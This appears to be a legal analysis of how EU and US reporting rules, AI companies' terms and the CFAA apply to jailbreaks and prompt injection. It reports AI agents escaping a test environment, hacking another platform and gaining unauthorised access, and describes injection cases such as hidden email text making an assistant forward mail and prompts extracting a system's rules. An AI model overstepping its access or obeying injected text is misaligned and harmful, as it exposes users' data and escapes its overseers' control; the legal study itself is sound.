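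The draft also limits reporting to cases where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents caused by "wrong, unexpected use" by the system's users. A provider that called a jailbreak unexpected use to avoid reporting it would have a weak argument, since people have been jailbreaking chatbots for years. The exclusion fits indirect injection even less well, because the outsider who wrote the injected text isn't a user. It isn't clear whether the Commission has issued the final guidance, which the Act required by August 2025.

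Article 55 already applies. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, they must do so without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, turns this into specific deadlines:

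- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law

Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The cybersecurity category isn't one of the four results in the Act's definition, so a developer that has signed the Code may have to report an attack that the definition might not cover.

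The first report describes the harm, the victims and the chain of events. In a later report, the company must analyse the cause, including the inputs to the model and any "circumventions" of its safeguards. The event is therefore reportable because of the harm, and the jailbreak is part of the explanation. Developers also have to look for incidents in police reports, the media, research papers and incident databases, so an outsider's entry in a public database could lead to a compulsory report.

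The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. That doubt matters to a developer that has to describe exactly how a user got past its safeguards.

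### Exploited flaws and leaked data in the EU

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware sold in the EU, and the online processing a product needs to work. According to Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66*, the Act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, fifteen months before most of its other rules. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

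According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. The manufacturer files through a single online platform. The report goes to the national computer security incident response team and, except in unusual circumstances, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

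A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The law firm Freshfields says the reporting duty covers products that went on sale before the rest of the Act applies. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that the reporting period can start however the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, including from a customer complaint or a news story, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

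In case C, the builder of the email assistant would have 24 hours to send a warning once it had reliable evidence of a real attack. The Act now also covers events like the attack on Cline, in which somebody published a tampered version of the coding assistant. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that organisations that look after open-source software must report too, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

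EchoLeak, the injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, probably wouldn't have been reportable, because researchers found it and Microsoft saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. The Act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. The OECD monitor, by contrast, records some demonstrations as incidents.

The duty doesn't depend on a flaw having a CVE number, so OpenAI's policy of generally not assigning them to flaws on its own servers wouldn't exempt it. But a service that exists only as a website is probably outside the Act, which covers products. If a company also sells a phone app that relies on the same servers, those servers are part of a product. So two companies with the same injection flaw could have different duties because only one has an app. Some large online services have a separate duty under another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which requires a warning within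 24 hours of a significant incident.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if personal data is involved. It defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must notify the data protection authority of a breach, if feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to notify the authority if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected.

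When an employer gives its staff the email assistant in case C, the employer is normally the controller and the builder only processes data for it. The builder must then tell the employer about the leak without undue delay, and the employer must notify the authority. A private person who uses the assistant for personal mail has no duty to notify the authority, so that duty would probably fall on the builder.

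Accidental disclosure also counts, so the company shouldn't wait to find out whether an injection caused the leak before notifying the authority.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing these rules. The proposal would extend the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours, require notification only when the risk to people is high, and create a single place to file reports under several EU laws. It is separate from the AI amendments that became law in July.

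### California, New York and the SEC

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
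- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

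These thresholds exclude most harm from jailbreaks. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot, follows its instructions for making a poison gas and kills three people, the developer doesn't have to report it under SB 53. A jailbreak that leads to a billion-dollar cyberattack might not count either if the attacker supervised each step, because the model would have acted under human oversight. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the capability gain test in Anthropic's severity scale.

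An injection could qualify at a much lower level of harm. Suppose hidden text makes an agent running on a frontier model change a machine's settings, and the machine injures one worker. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the developer would have to decide whether the model was out of control or only under the wrong person's control, and there is a reasonable case for either reading. "Loss of control" is harder to argue when a user jailbreaks a model to do the same thing, because the user is directing it on purpose. This is one of the few cases where the difference between the two attacks could decide whether the law requires a report.

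New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a critical failure of their technical controls if the failure demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. A serious jailbreak could have met that test before anyone was hurt. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the test with incident categories close to California's, but kept a 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's.

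A 2023 rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies in any industry to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is an unauthorised occurrence on, or conducted through, the company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them. Systems that the company uses but doesn't own also count, so an employer might have to disclose a leak through another company's email assistant.

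### The three cases under each law

The table applies these laws to the three cases and to a more harmful version of each. It assumes that the model is capable enough for Article 55 and SB 53, that its developer has signed the Code of Practice, that the product is sold as an app in the EU, and that the companies are listed in the US. In the harmful versions:

- **Case A:** the user follows the chatbot's instructions for making a poison and kills three people.
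- **Case B:** organised fraudsters repeat the refund trick until a large retailer suffers a material loss.
- **Case C:** the stranger's email reaches every mailbox at a hospital company and leaks thousands of patients' records.

| Case | AI Act, Article 55 and Code | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR | SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: forbidden text | No | No | Probably not | No | No | No |
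| A: three deaths | Yes, 10 days | No | Probably not | No | No, too few victims | No |
| B: one late refund | No | No | Doubtful | No | No | No, not material |
| B: material loss | Doubtful | No | Possibly, by the bot's supplier | No, unless customers' data is affected | No | Probably, 4 business days |
| C: one person's mail | Probably not | No | Yes, 24 hours | Yes, 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | No | No, not material |
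| C: patients' records | Probably, 5 days | No | Yes, 24 hours | Yes, 72 hours, and tell the patients | No, unless it meets one of the harm tests | Probably, 4 business days |

Case B is uncertain because it isn't obvious that anything was insecure. If the retailer gave its bot the power to issue refunds and the bot issued them, a lawyer could call the loss a bad business decision. Another lawyer could argue that the occurrence was unauthorised because the fraudsters used the bot to change the retailer's accounts without permission. The second argument is more convincing for organised fraud, but one person who pleads for a late refund looks more like an ordinary customer than an attacker.

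The leak of patients' records could lead to four reports about the same email. The assistant's builder would report to the national response team, the hospital company to a data protection authority and to its investors, and the model developer to the AI Office. Each deadline runs from a different moment, and each organisation may know only part of what happened. In its draft guidance, the Commission acknowledges that the AI Act can overlap with the GDPR, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, and promises to explain later how they fit together.

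A public filing could also draw attention to a flaw that the builder hasn't fixed. The SEC lets companies leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and they can delay filing if the Attorney General finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the response team that receives a report can delay sharing it with teams in other countries for security reasons.

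Some serious events aren't reportable under any of these laws. If the user in case A had jailbroken a small model that falls below the thresholds of Article 55 and SB 53, nobody would have to report the three deaths. A company also doesn't have to report an injection flaw that researchers have demonstrated but no attacker has used, even if it leaves the flaw unfixed for months, as happened with Grok. In the US, a company may not have to report a leak of one person's private messages either. Every state has a data breach law, but these laws usually cover only listed kinds of information, such as Social Security numbers and bank details.

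### Is a bypassed refusal a security breach?

The Cyber Resilience Act's wording gives some support for treating a jailbreak as an exploited vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include actions that could harm people other than the system's users. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison has arguably exploited a susceptibility in a way that could harm others. The developer's terms may also forbid this, in which case the user acted without permission.

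The argument against this is stronger. The Act's preamble describes active exploitation as a security breach caused by a malicious actor using a flaw. Case A involves no such breach, for the same reasons it normally doesn't qualify for a CVE number. The other reading would also be unworkable. Users of a popular chatbot may get past its refusals many times a day, and the developer would have to consider a 24-hour warning for each new technique.

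The answer can change if the refusal protects data, even if the technique is identical to the one in case A. Suppose a model has memorised somebody's medical details from its training data and its developer has trained it not to reveal them. A user who gets past that refusal obtains personal data that the developer tried to keep confidential, so there is a good case for calling this a breach of security under the GDPR.

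EU law comes closest to regulating jailbreaks directly in the July amendment to the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban includes systems designed for other purposes if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the preamble, possible safeguards include refusal training and prompt filters, and providers should take corrective measures when people circumvent them.

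A provider that learns of a jailbreak producing such images must therefore address it, but the ban doesn't itself require the provider to report it to an authority. For this kind of content, the duty to address the jailbreak may be more useful than a duty to report it, since fixing it helps victims more.

### The first reports

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. These incidents are the first test of the AI Act's rules on incidents, though neither involved a user's jailbreak or an outsider's prompt injection. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), an article for a training company, reports that OpenAI filed a serious incident report even though the Act may not have required one.

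*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The doubt arises because the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, covers serious incidents throughout a model's life and names cyberattacks as a trigger for reporting. A developer could therefore have to report an incident under the voluntary Code but not under the Act.

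OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents to the EU AI Office, which judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is studying the replies and could open formal investigations as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

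## What do terms of service say about jailbreaks and injections?

Contracts are the first place to look when working out who pays for the damage after an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit users from bypassing their safeguards. Neither company's consumer terms specifically cover what happens when a stranger hijacks a user's assistant, so that loss falls under more general clauses, which mostly place it on the user or the application builder.

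### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also ban "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Neither document names jailbreaks or prompt injection.

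Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids intentionally bypassing its products' guardrails without Anthropic's authorisation. It gives "jailbreaking or prompt injection" as examples, and describes both as telling the model to produce harmful outputs. This fits case A, where a user persuades a chatbot to produce forbidden content, but it is an odd description of prompt injection. In case C, a stranger's email makes an assistant forward private messages, and nobody asks the model for the kind of content it was trained to refuse.

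The usage policy's wording matches an older view of the two attacks. Anthropic used to tell programmers that both occur when users craft prompts to exploit a model. Its current guidance, *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, groups jailbreaks with direct injection, where the user is the adversary. It treats indirect injection separately because the user is trusted in that case. The usage policy doesn't make this distinction.

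Other companies' terms differ in which techniques they name. Google's May 2024 terms listed jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection as forms of abuse, except in its own testing programmes. Microsoft's 2025 consumer agreement gave jailbreaking an AI system as an example of circumventing restrictions. According to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*, from January 2026 the social network X banned bypass attempts, including those made through jailbreaking and "prompt engineering or injection". Prompt engineering normally just means wording a request carefully, so the ban makes sense only because it is limited to bypass attempts.

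### Researchers and hijacked users

OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing affects researchers most. OpenAI invites some tests through its bug bounties, but its public safety bounty excludes most jailbreaks. A researcher who tries case A on ChatGPT and reports the result has therefore probably broken the policy, even if the report is useful. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that permissions in existing agreements still apply. A researcher without an agreement has to rely on OpenAI choosing not to enforce the rule.

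Anthropic's policy allows security research on systems the researcher owns, but that exception appears under the heading on hacking, not beside the ban on jailbreaking. In its technical guidance, Anthropic advises application builders to test their own agents with documents that contain injection attempts. A builder could reasonably treat that advice as authorisation.

The word "intentionally" in Anthropic's usage policy should protect the user in case C, who only asked for a summary of the day's mail. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bans bypassing protective measures, but that ban doesn't include the word, and neither do OpenAI's bans. Even so, it would be hard to prove that someone bypassed a safeguard by opening an email.

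The user could still lose the account. OpenAI can suspend anyone whose use "could cause risk or harm", without showing that they broke the terms, and Anthropic can act on suspicion. This matters most in the compound attack, where hidden text in a document asks for forbidden content. The forbidden content would appear in the company's records under the account of a user who never requested it. Users can appeal, but a user who never saw the hidden text may not know what to tell the company.

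Both companies also have clauses about agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions agentic features take, and the content those features share, "on your behalf". Anthropic makes consumers responsible for "all Actions", which it defines as things its services do on the user's behalf based on the user's inputs, and warns that these actions may not operate as the user intended.

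The user in case C could argue that the assistant forwarded the mail on the stranger's behalf, following the stranger's input. That is a fair reading of both definitions, but other clauses weaken the argument. Both companies hold users responsible for all activity under their accounts, and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for losses from third-party content. OpenAI tells users that they connect outside applications at their own risk and should connect only those they know and trust. That advice doesn't help much with email, because a trusted mail program still delivers messages from strangers.

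### From model developer to application builder to user

An application builder signs the model developer's business terms and then writes terms for its own users. The business terms make the builder responsible for what those users do. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement, for example, holds the builder responsible for everything end users do through its application and forbids the builder to "permit" them to bypass safety measures. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

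It is unclear what "permit" requires. Since no builder can stop every jailbreak, the sensible reading is that the builder must take reasonable precautions and act against users it catches. Those precautions might include the ones in Anthropic's guidance: screening inputs, throttling or banning repeat offenders, labelling outside content as untrusted and giving the model as few permissions as possible. That guidance isn't a contract, but OpenAI's service terms require builders to follow the documentation when using its API and to ensure that their users do too. Any safety instructions in the documentation could therefore become contractual duties.

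The model developers also limit what they owe if something goes wrong. They provide their services "as is", with few or no promises about quality, and cap the damages they will pay. They also ask for indemnities, which are promises to cover the developer's costs if a third party sues it.

| Contract | Most the model developer normally owes | Who must indemnify the developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Business users only |
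| OpenAI, consumers in Europe | No fixed cap | Business users only |
| Anthropic, consumers | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Every user |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | 12 months' fees | The application builder |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | The application builder |

A consumer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Anthropic's limit for businesses can be even lower for trial products, for which its *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees.

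In the business contracts, the liability caps don't apply to indemnities, and the indemnities builders give are much broader than those they get. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a builder must cover third-party claims related to its own or its users' inputs, or to use that violates the usage policy. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the builder must cover any claim related to its application. In return, Anthropic and OpenAI cover claims that their services or outputs infringe intellectual property, such as copyright, but not claims about leaked mail or dangerous instructions.

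If a builder pays a model developer $50,000 a year and an injection costs the builder $2 million, the builder could recover at most $50,000, and only if it could show the developer had broken the contract or was otherwise at fault. But if the victims sued the developer, the builder might have to cover all of the developer's resulting costs. However, OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and Anthropic can't claim an indemnity to the extent that a lawsuit arises from its own violation of the law or breach of the agreement.

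### When the copyright indemnity lapses

OpenAI's service terms withdraw its copyright indemnity for outputs if the customer or its end users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features or restrictions. Microsoft's 2023 copyright promise to business customers similarly applied only if they used the company's built-in guardrails and filters.

The difference between a jailbreak and an indirect injection could matter here. If a user of a writing tool jailbreaks the model into reproducing a song's lyrics and the songwriter sues the tool's builder, OpenAI could refuse to pay because an end user ignored a restriction, even if the builder had every filter switched on. If hidden text in a web page causes the model to reproduce the lyrics, neither the builder nor the user has ignored a restriction, so this exclusion shouldn't apply.

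The result could be different under Anthropic's terms, which exclude indemnity for claims to the extent that they arise from inputs or other data the customer provides. The web page could count as such data because the builder's application supplied it to the model. A builder with the same product could therefore have a copyright indemnity for an injection under one contract but not the other.

The lapse has little effect on the leak in case C. OpenAI never offered an indemnity against leaked mail, so a company doesn't lose one by leaving OpenAI's Lockdown Mode off.

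### Who bears the loss in the three cases?

In case A, the user has broken the model developer's terms. If the chatbot is Anthropic's own and someone injured by the content sues Anthropic, the user owes Anthropic an indemnity. An individual OpenAI user doesn't owe OpenAI one unless they use the service as a business. Most individuals who owe an indemnity couldn't pay for a serious injury.

If the chatbot belongs to an application builder, the builder indemnifies the model developer for the user's breach, even though the developer is the one that can fix the flaw. The builder can require an indemnity from the user in its own terms, but would have the same trouble collecting it.

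In case B, a customer persuades a shop's support bot to grant a late refund. Neither model developer wrote the refund rule, so the bans on bypassing the developers' own safeguards don't fit this case well. Anthropic also forbids using its products to circumvent the guardrails of "other platforms or services", but lists this under fraudulent and abusive practices. A customer who poses as a manager probably breaks that rule and OpenAI's ban on deceit and impersonation, while one who only pleads until the bot grants the refund probably breaks neither.

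Either way, the shop bears the loss, because both developers make business customers responsible for checking that outputs are suitable for their use. The shop could try to recover the refund under its own terms of sale. If it bought the bot from a supplier, it could also check whether the supply contract promised that the bot would enforce its rules.

In case C, the result depends on who made the assistant. If it is ChatGPT or Claude connected to a mailbox, the US terms cap the user's claim at a few hundred dollars, and the developer will argue that the user is responsible for what the agent did.

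If a company other than the model developer built the assistant, that company's terms set out what it owes the user. Loyal Agents, which compares AI companies' consumer terms, points out that the provider of an agent can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model developer accepts none. A provider that did so would usually have to pay any resulting claims alone, because the developer's liability cap would still limit what the provider could recover from the developer.

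The people whose messages leaked might sue the model developer too. Under Anthropic's terms, the stranger's email is arguably an input that the builder submitted, so the builder would have to indemnify Anthropic even though neither the builder nor the user broke a rule. OpenAI's wording leads to the same result because the claim relates to the builder's application. The stranger, who caused the loss, probably never agreed to any of these contracts, and Anthropic can't bind them just by writing that its usage policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs".

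### Limits on what a contract can do

Consumer law overrides some of these clauses. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* ban bypassing safeguards, as the US version does, but for consumers they replace the "as is" disclaimer with a promise of reasonable skill and care. OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that its breach of the terms causes, or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. It would struggle to call case C unforeseeable, since it publishes warnings about prompt injection and sells a product with a mode designed to limit the damage.

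Under EU law, a standard term also doesn't bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. A consumer could challenge a clause that made them pay for a stranger's attack that they couldn't see and the company knew was possible. British law has a similar test. Businesses get less protection, and OpenAI's European terms restore the cap and the indemnity for business use.

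American consumers have fewer protections. California law, which governs OpenAI's US consumer terms, doesn't let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, but a successful injection will rarely involve either. OpenAI's US users also agree to settle disputes through individual arbitration instead of class actions, though they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. If one malicious email hit 10,000 of them, each would have a small claim and little reason to pursue it.

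Contracts also don't bind injured outsiders. Someone poisoned in a more harmful version of case A, or a friend whose messages leaked in case C, never accepted a liability cap and can sue the model developer or the application builder for whatever the general law allows. An indemnity determines which company ultimately pays, but if the builder goes bankrupt, the developer still owes the victim the full amount.

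### Did the New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

OpenAI has used its terms in at least one case to attack how a critic gathered evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included examples of a model reproducing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI wrote in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, using deceptive prompts that violated its terms and contained parts of the articles.

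The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that what OpenAI called hacking was simply using its products to look for evidence of copying. The Times hadn't broken into an account or taken another user's data. If the prompts got past training or filters meant to stop the model from repeating articles, "jailbreak" would be more accurate than "hack".

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed. News publishers then sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the accusation that they had manufactured their examples. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Neither the April ruling nor the order decided whether the newspaper's prompts had broken OpenAI's terms.

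A breach of the terms wouldn't show whether OpenAI had copied the articles. The number of attempts is more relevant, because readers are unlikely to replace a subscription with ChatGPT if it takes thousands of tries to get an article. Ordinary users' conversations are better evidence on that point than the wording of the terms.

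## Does the person who writes the prompt break the law?

Breaking a chatbot's terms of service isn't by itself a crime in the United States. Liability under the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), depends on whether a person got into a computer, or part of one, without permission. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account, as in case A, probably hasn't done that. The stranger in case C, whose email makes an assistant forward private messages, has done something much closer to hacking, but the CFAA doesn't fit that case neatly because the stranger never opens the victim's mailbox.

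### The elements of the Act

The Act allows both criminal charges and private lawsuits. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's note on an appeal decision, lists what a company must prove to win a civil claim over stolen information:

- The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
- The defendant had no authorisation, or exceeded it.
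- The defendant obtained information that way.
- The information came from a "protected computer", which in practice means almost any computer on the internet.
- The loss came to at least $5,000 within a year.

Prosecutors can bring the basic charge without proving that loss.

A separate provision covers anyone who knowingly transmits a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a computer. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar apply both provisions to prompts and explain that "damage" means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Confidentiality isn't in the definition, so courts have generally held that revealing a secret isn't damage. A leak that CVSS would rate as high severity can therefore involve no damage under the Act.

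"Loss" is broader and includes the reasonable cost of investigating an attack, responding to it and restoring the system, though the Supreme Court has indicated that the cost must come from technological harm. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Shooting the Messenger*, examines whether a company can count the cost of fixing a flaw that a researcher disclosed. If it can, a developer could easily meet the $5,000 threshold itself by spending that much on a new filter.

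### What Van Buren changed

Courts used to disagree about whether people broke the Act if they had permission to use a computer but used it for a forbidden purpose. Some treated a breach of the terms of service as exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court rejected this broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where a police officer took money to search a police database. The officer broke the rules on what the database was for, but this was not a crime under the Act because he was allowed to use it.

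The Court described the test as "gates up or down". A person either can or can't enter a computer, or a particular area of it such as a file or folder. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* notes that the 6–3 decision didn't fully resolve the disagreement. In particular, it didn't settle whether a gate has to be technical or can be a written rule.

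The law still clearly prohibits using stolen credentials. In *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a former employee who had used another employee's password. A platform can also withdraw permission it has given. In a 2016 case against Power Ventures, the same court held that Facebook could revoke the company's access, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised access. A user who opens a new account to continue jailbreaking after a ban is therefore in a worse legal position than one whose account is still open.

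### Is a refusal a barrier to access?

Albert and colleagues use "prompt injection" for attacks like case A as well as case C. They conclude that there is a reasonable but not definitive argument that someone with an ordinary account violates the Act by getting past a model's safeguards.

The argument for liability relies on the Supreme Court's wording. In one passage, the Court described obtaining information from areas of a computer that are "off limits", without requiring the person to enter those areas. Information behind a safety filter could be off limits in this sense. SQL injection supports the argument, since the attacker types a database command into a website's search box, which is also open to everyone. Khanna's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal". If using code to get around a website's restrictions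 is hacking, it isn't obvious why using English to get around a model's restrictions should be different. Kilovaty's *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) also argues that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law.

The argument against liability is that a refusal limits what the model writes, not which parts of the system the user can access. Albert and colleagues compare the user to a thief who talks through a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which is wrong but isn't breaking in. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) likewise argues that, after *Van Buren*, misusing a site you can lawfully access doesn't violate the Act. A refusal would also be a poor way to define a crime, because a model may refuse a question and then answer it when the user innocently rewords it, so people could break the law without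 knowing it.

For case A, the argument against liability is stronger. SQL injection typically extracts existing records that the visitor has no right to see, whereas a model composes a forbidden recipe on request instead of retrieving it from a restricted part of the computer. The argument for liability gets stronger if the prompt extracts stored, restricted data, such as another customer's file.

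Treating a model as one large database, with no separate areas, seems more likely to narrow liability than widen it, because a user who is allowed into the only area can't enter one that is off limits. Albert and colleagues suggest that it would widen liability.

### The Act and the three cases

| Element | Case A: forbidden text | Case B: late refund | Case C: forwarded mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | By the user | By the customer | Through the user's assistant; the stranger only sent an email |
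| Authorisation | Yes, through an account | Yes for chatting, doubtful for changing the shop's accounts | The user has it and the stranger doesn't |
| Damage | None | Doubtful | None from the leak alone |
| Loss | At most, the developer's cost of responding | Probably not the refund itself | The cost of investigating and responding |
| Violation? | Probably not | Probably not, but a lie may be fraud | Uncertain |

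In case B, the shop's lawyer could argue that the customer used the support bot to reach the shop's accounts, an area closed to customers. This argument is stronger than any in case A, but the shop had invited customers to talk to the bot and given it permission to issue refunds. A customer who only pleads hasn't deceived anyone, but one who poses as a manager may have committed ordinary fraud, which a prosecutor could charge without proving anything about computer access.

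Case C is the most obvious wrong of the three. But Albert and colleagues point out that the innocent user may be the one who accesses the system, without knowing about the hidden instructions or intending any harm. Khanna, an undergraduate at Cornell University, makes the same point about gates. The stranger plants text in an email that the assistant is allowed to read, and the assistant then passes through every gate with valid permission. Khanna proposes amending the Act to cover cases where someone forces an authorised system to act outside its user's aims.

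An amendment would make the law clearer, but a prosecutor may not need one. Under a general federal statute, a person who wilfully causes someone else to do an act is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. A stranger who logged in and copied the messages would plainly have violated the CFAA, so there is a good argument that using the victim's assistant to do it is no different. Albert and colleagues discuss a similar theory for attacks on training data, in which an innocent party is only a conduit. They call the theory novel and say courts might not accept it. The general statute also doesn't help a victim who wants to sue.

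The damage provision would be more useful if the hidden text were an instruction to delete the mail. A court would still have to decide whether an English sentence is a "command" under the Act. Albert and colleagues cite one court that defined the term as something sent to a computer to make it do something, which easily covers a prompt. But a judge suggested a narrower, more technical reading in a 2008 case about students who planned a talk on flaws in Boston's subway tickets.

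Albert and colleagues also think a damage claim based on a plain English prompt could violate the constitutional right to free speech. That worry is reasonable if the claim is against a person talking to a chatbot, but it's much weaker in case C, since laws against fraud also punish people for what they write.

### Who is using the assistant?

Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In March 2026, a lower court barred the assistant from customers' password-protected accounts because Amazon hadn't authorised it. A federal appeal court lifted the ban in August, holding that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

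McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution for using agents.

The ruling could support either side in case C. The stranger could argue that the user was operating the assistant and so accessed the mailbox with permission. The victim could answer that if an assistant is only a tool, the person responsible is whoever was directing it, which at that moment was the stranger. The victim has the better argument, because Perplexity's customers had asked for the shopping, while the user in case C never asked the assistant to forward the mail.

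But the court limited its decision. Cooley explains that Perplexity's assistant worked through the customer's own machine, and that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. An email assistant may well run on its builder's servers. The decision also concerned only a preliminary ban, so the lower court still has to decide the case.

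California's computer crime law may fit case C better. According to McCarthy, the court said that law focuses on "the person accessing or causing the access". A stranger who hides instructions in an email can't easily deny causing what followed.

### OpenEvidence and the system prompt

OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued three competitors in 2025. In the first suit, filed in February, OpenEvidence (2025) accused Pathway Medical of using dozens of prompt injection attacks to extract proprietary information. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reports that Pathway also allegedly impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get around the limits on who could use the system. These allegations raise different legal questions. Using somebody else's identity to get in resembles using a stolen password,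 whereas asking a chatbot for its instructions resembles case A.

Bush and Gray, in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, quote several prompts from the Pathway case file, including a question about which model the system used and a request to repeat its rules. Pathway replied that the answers couldn't be trade secrets because, by OpenEvidence's own account, any member of the public could easily get them by asking. It also argued that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites.

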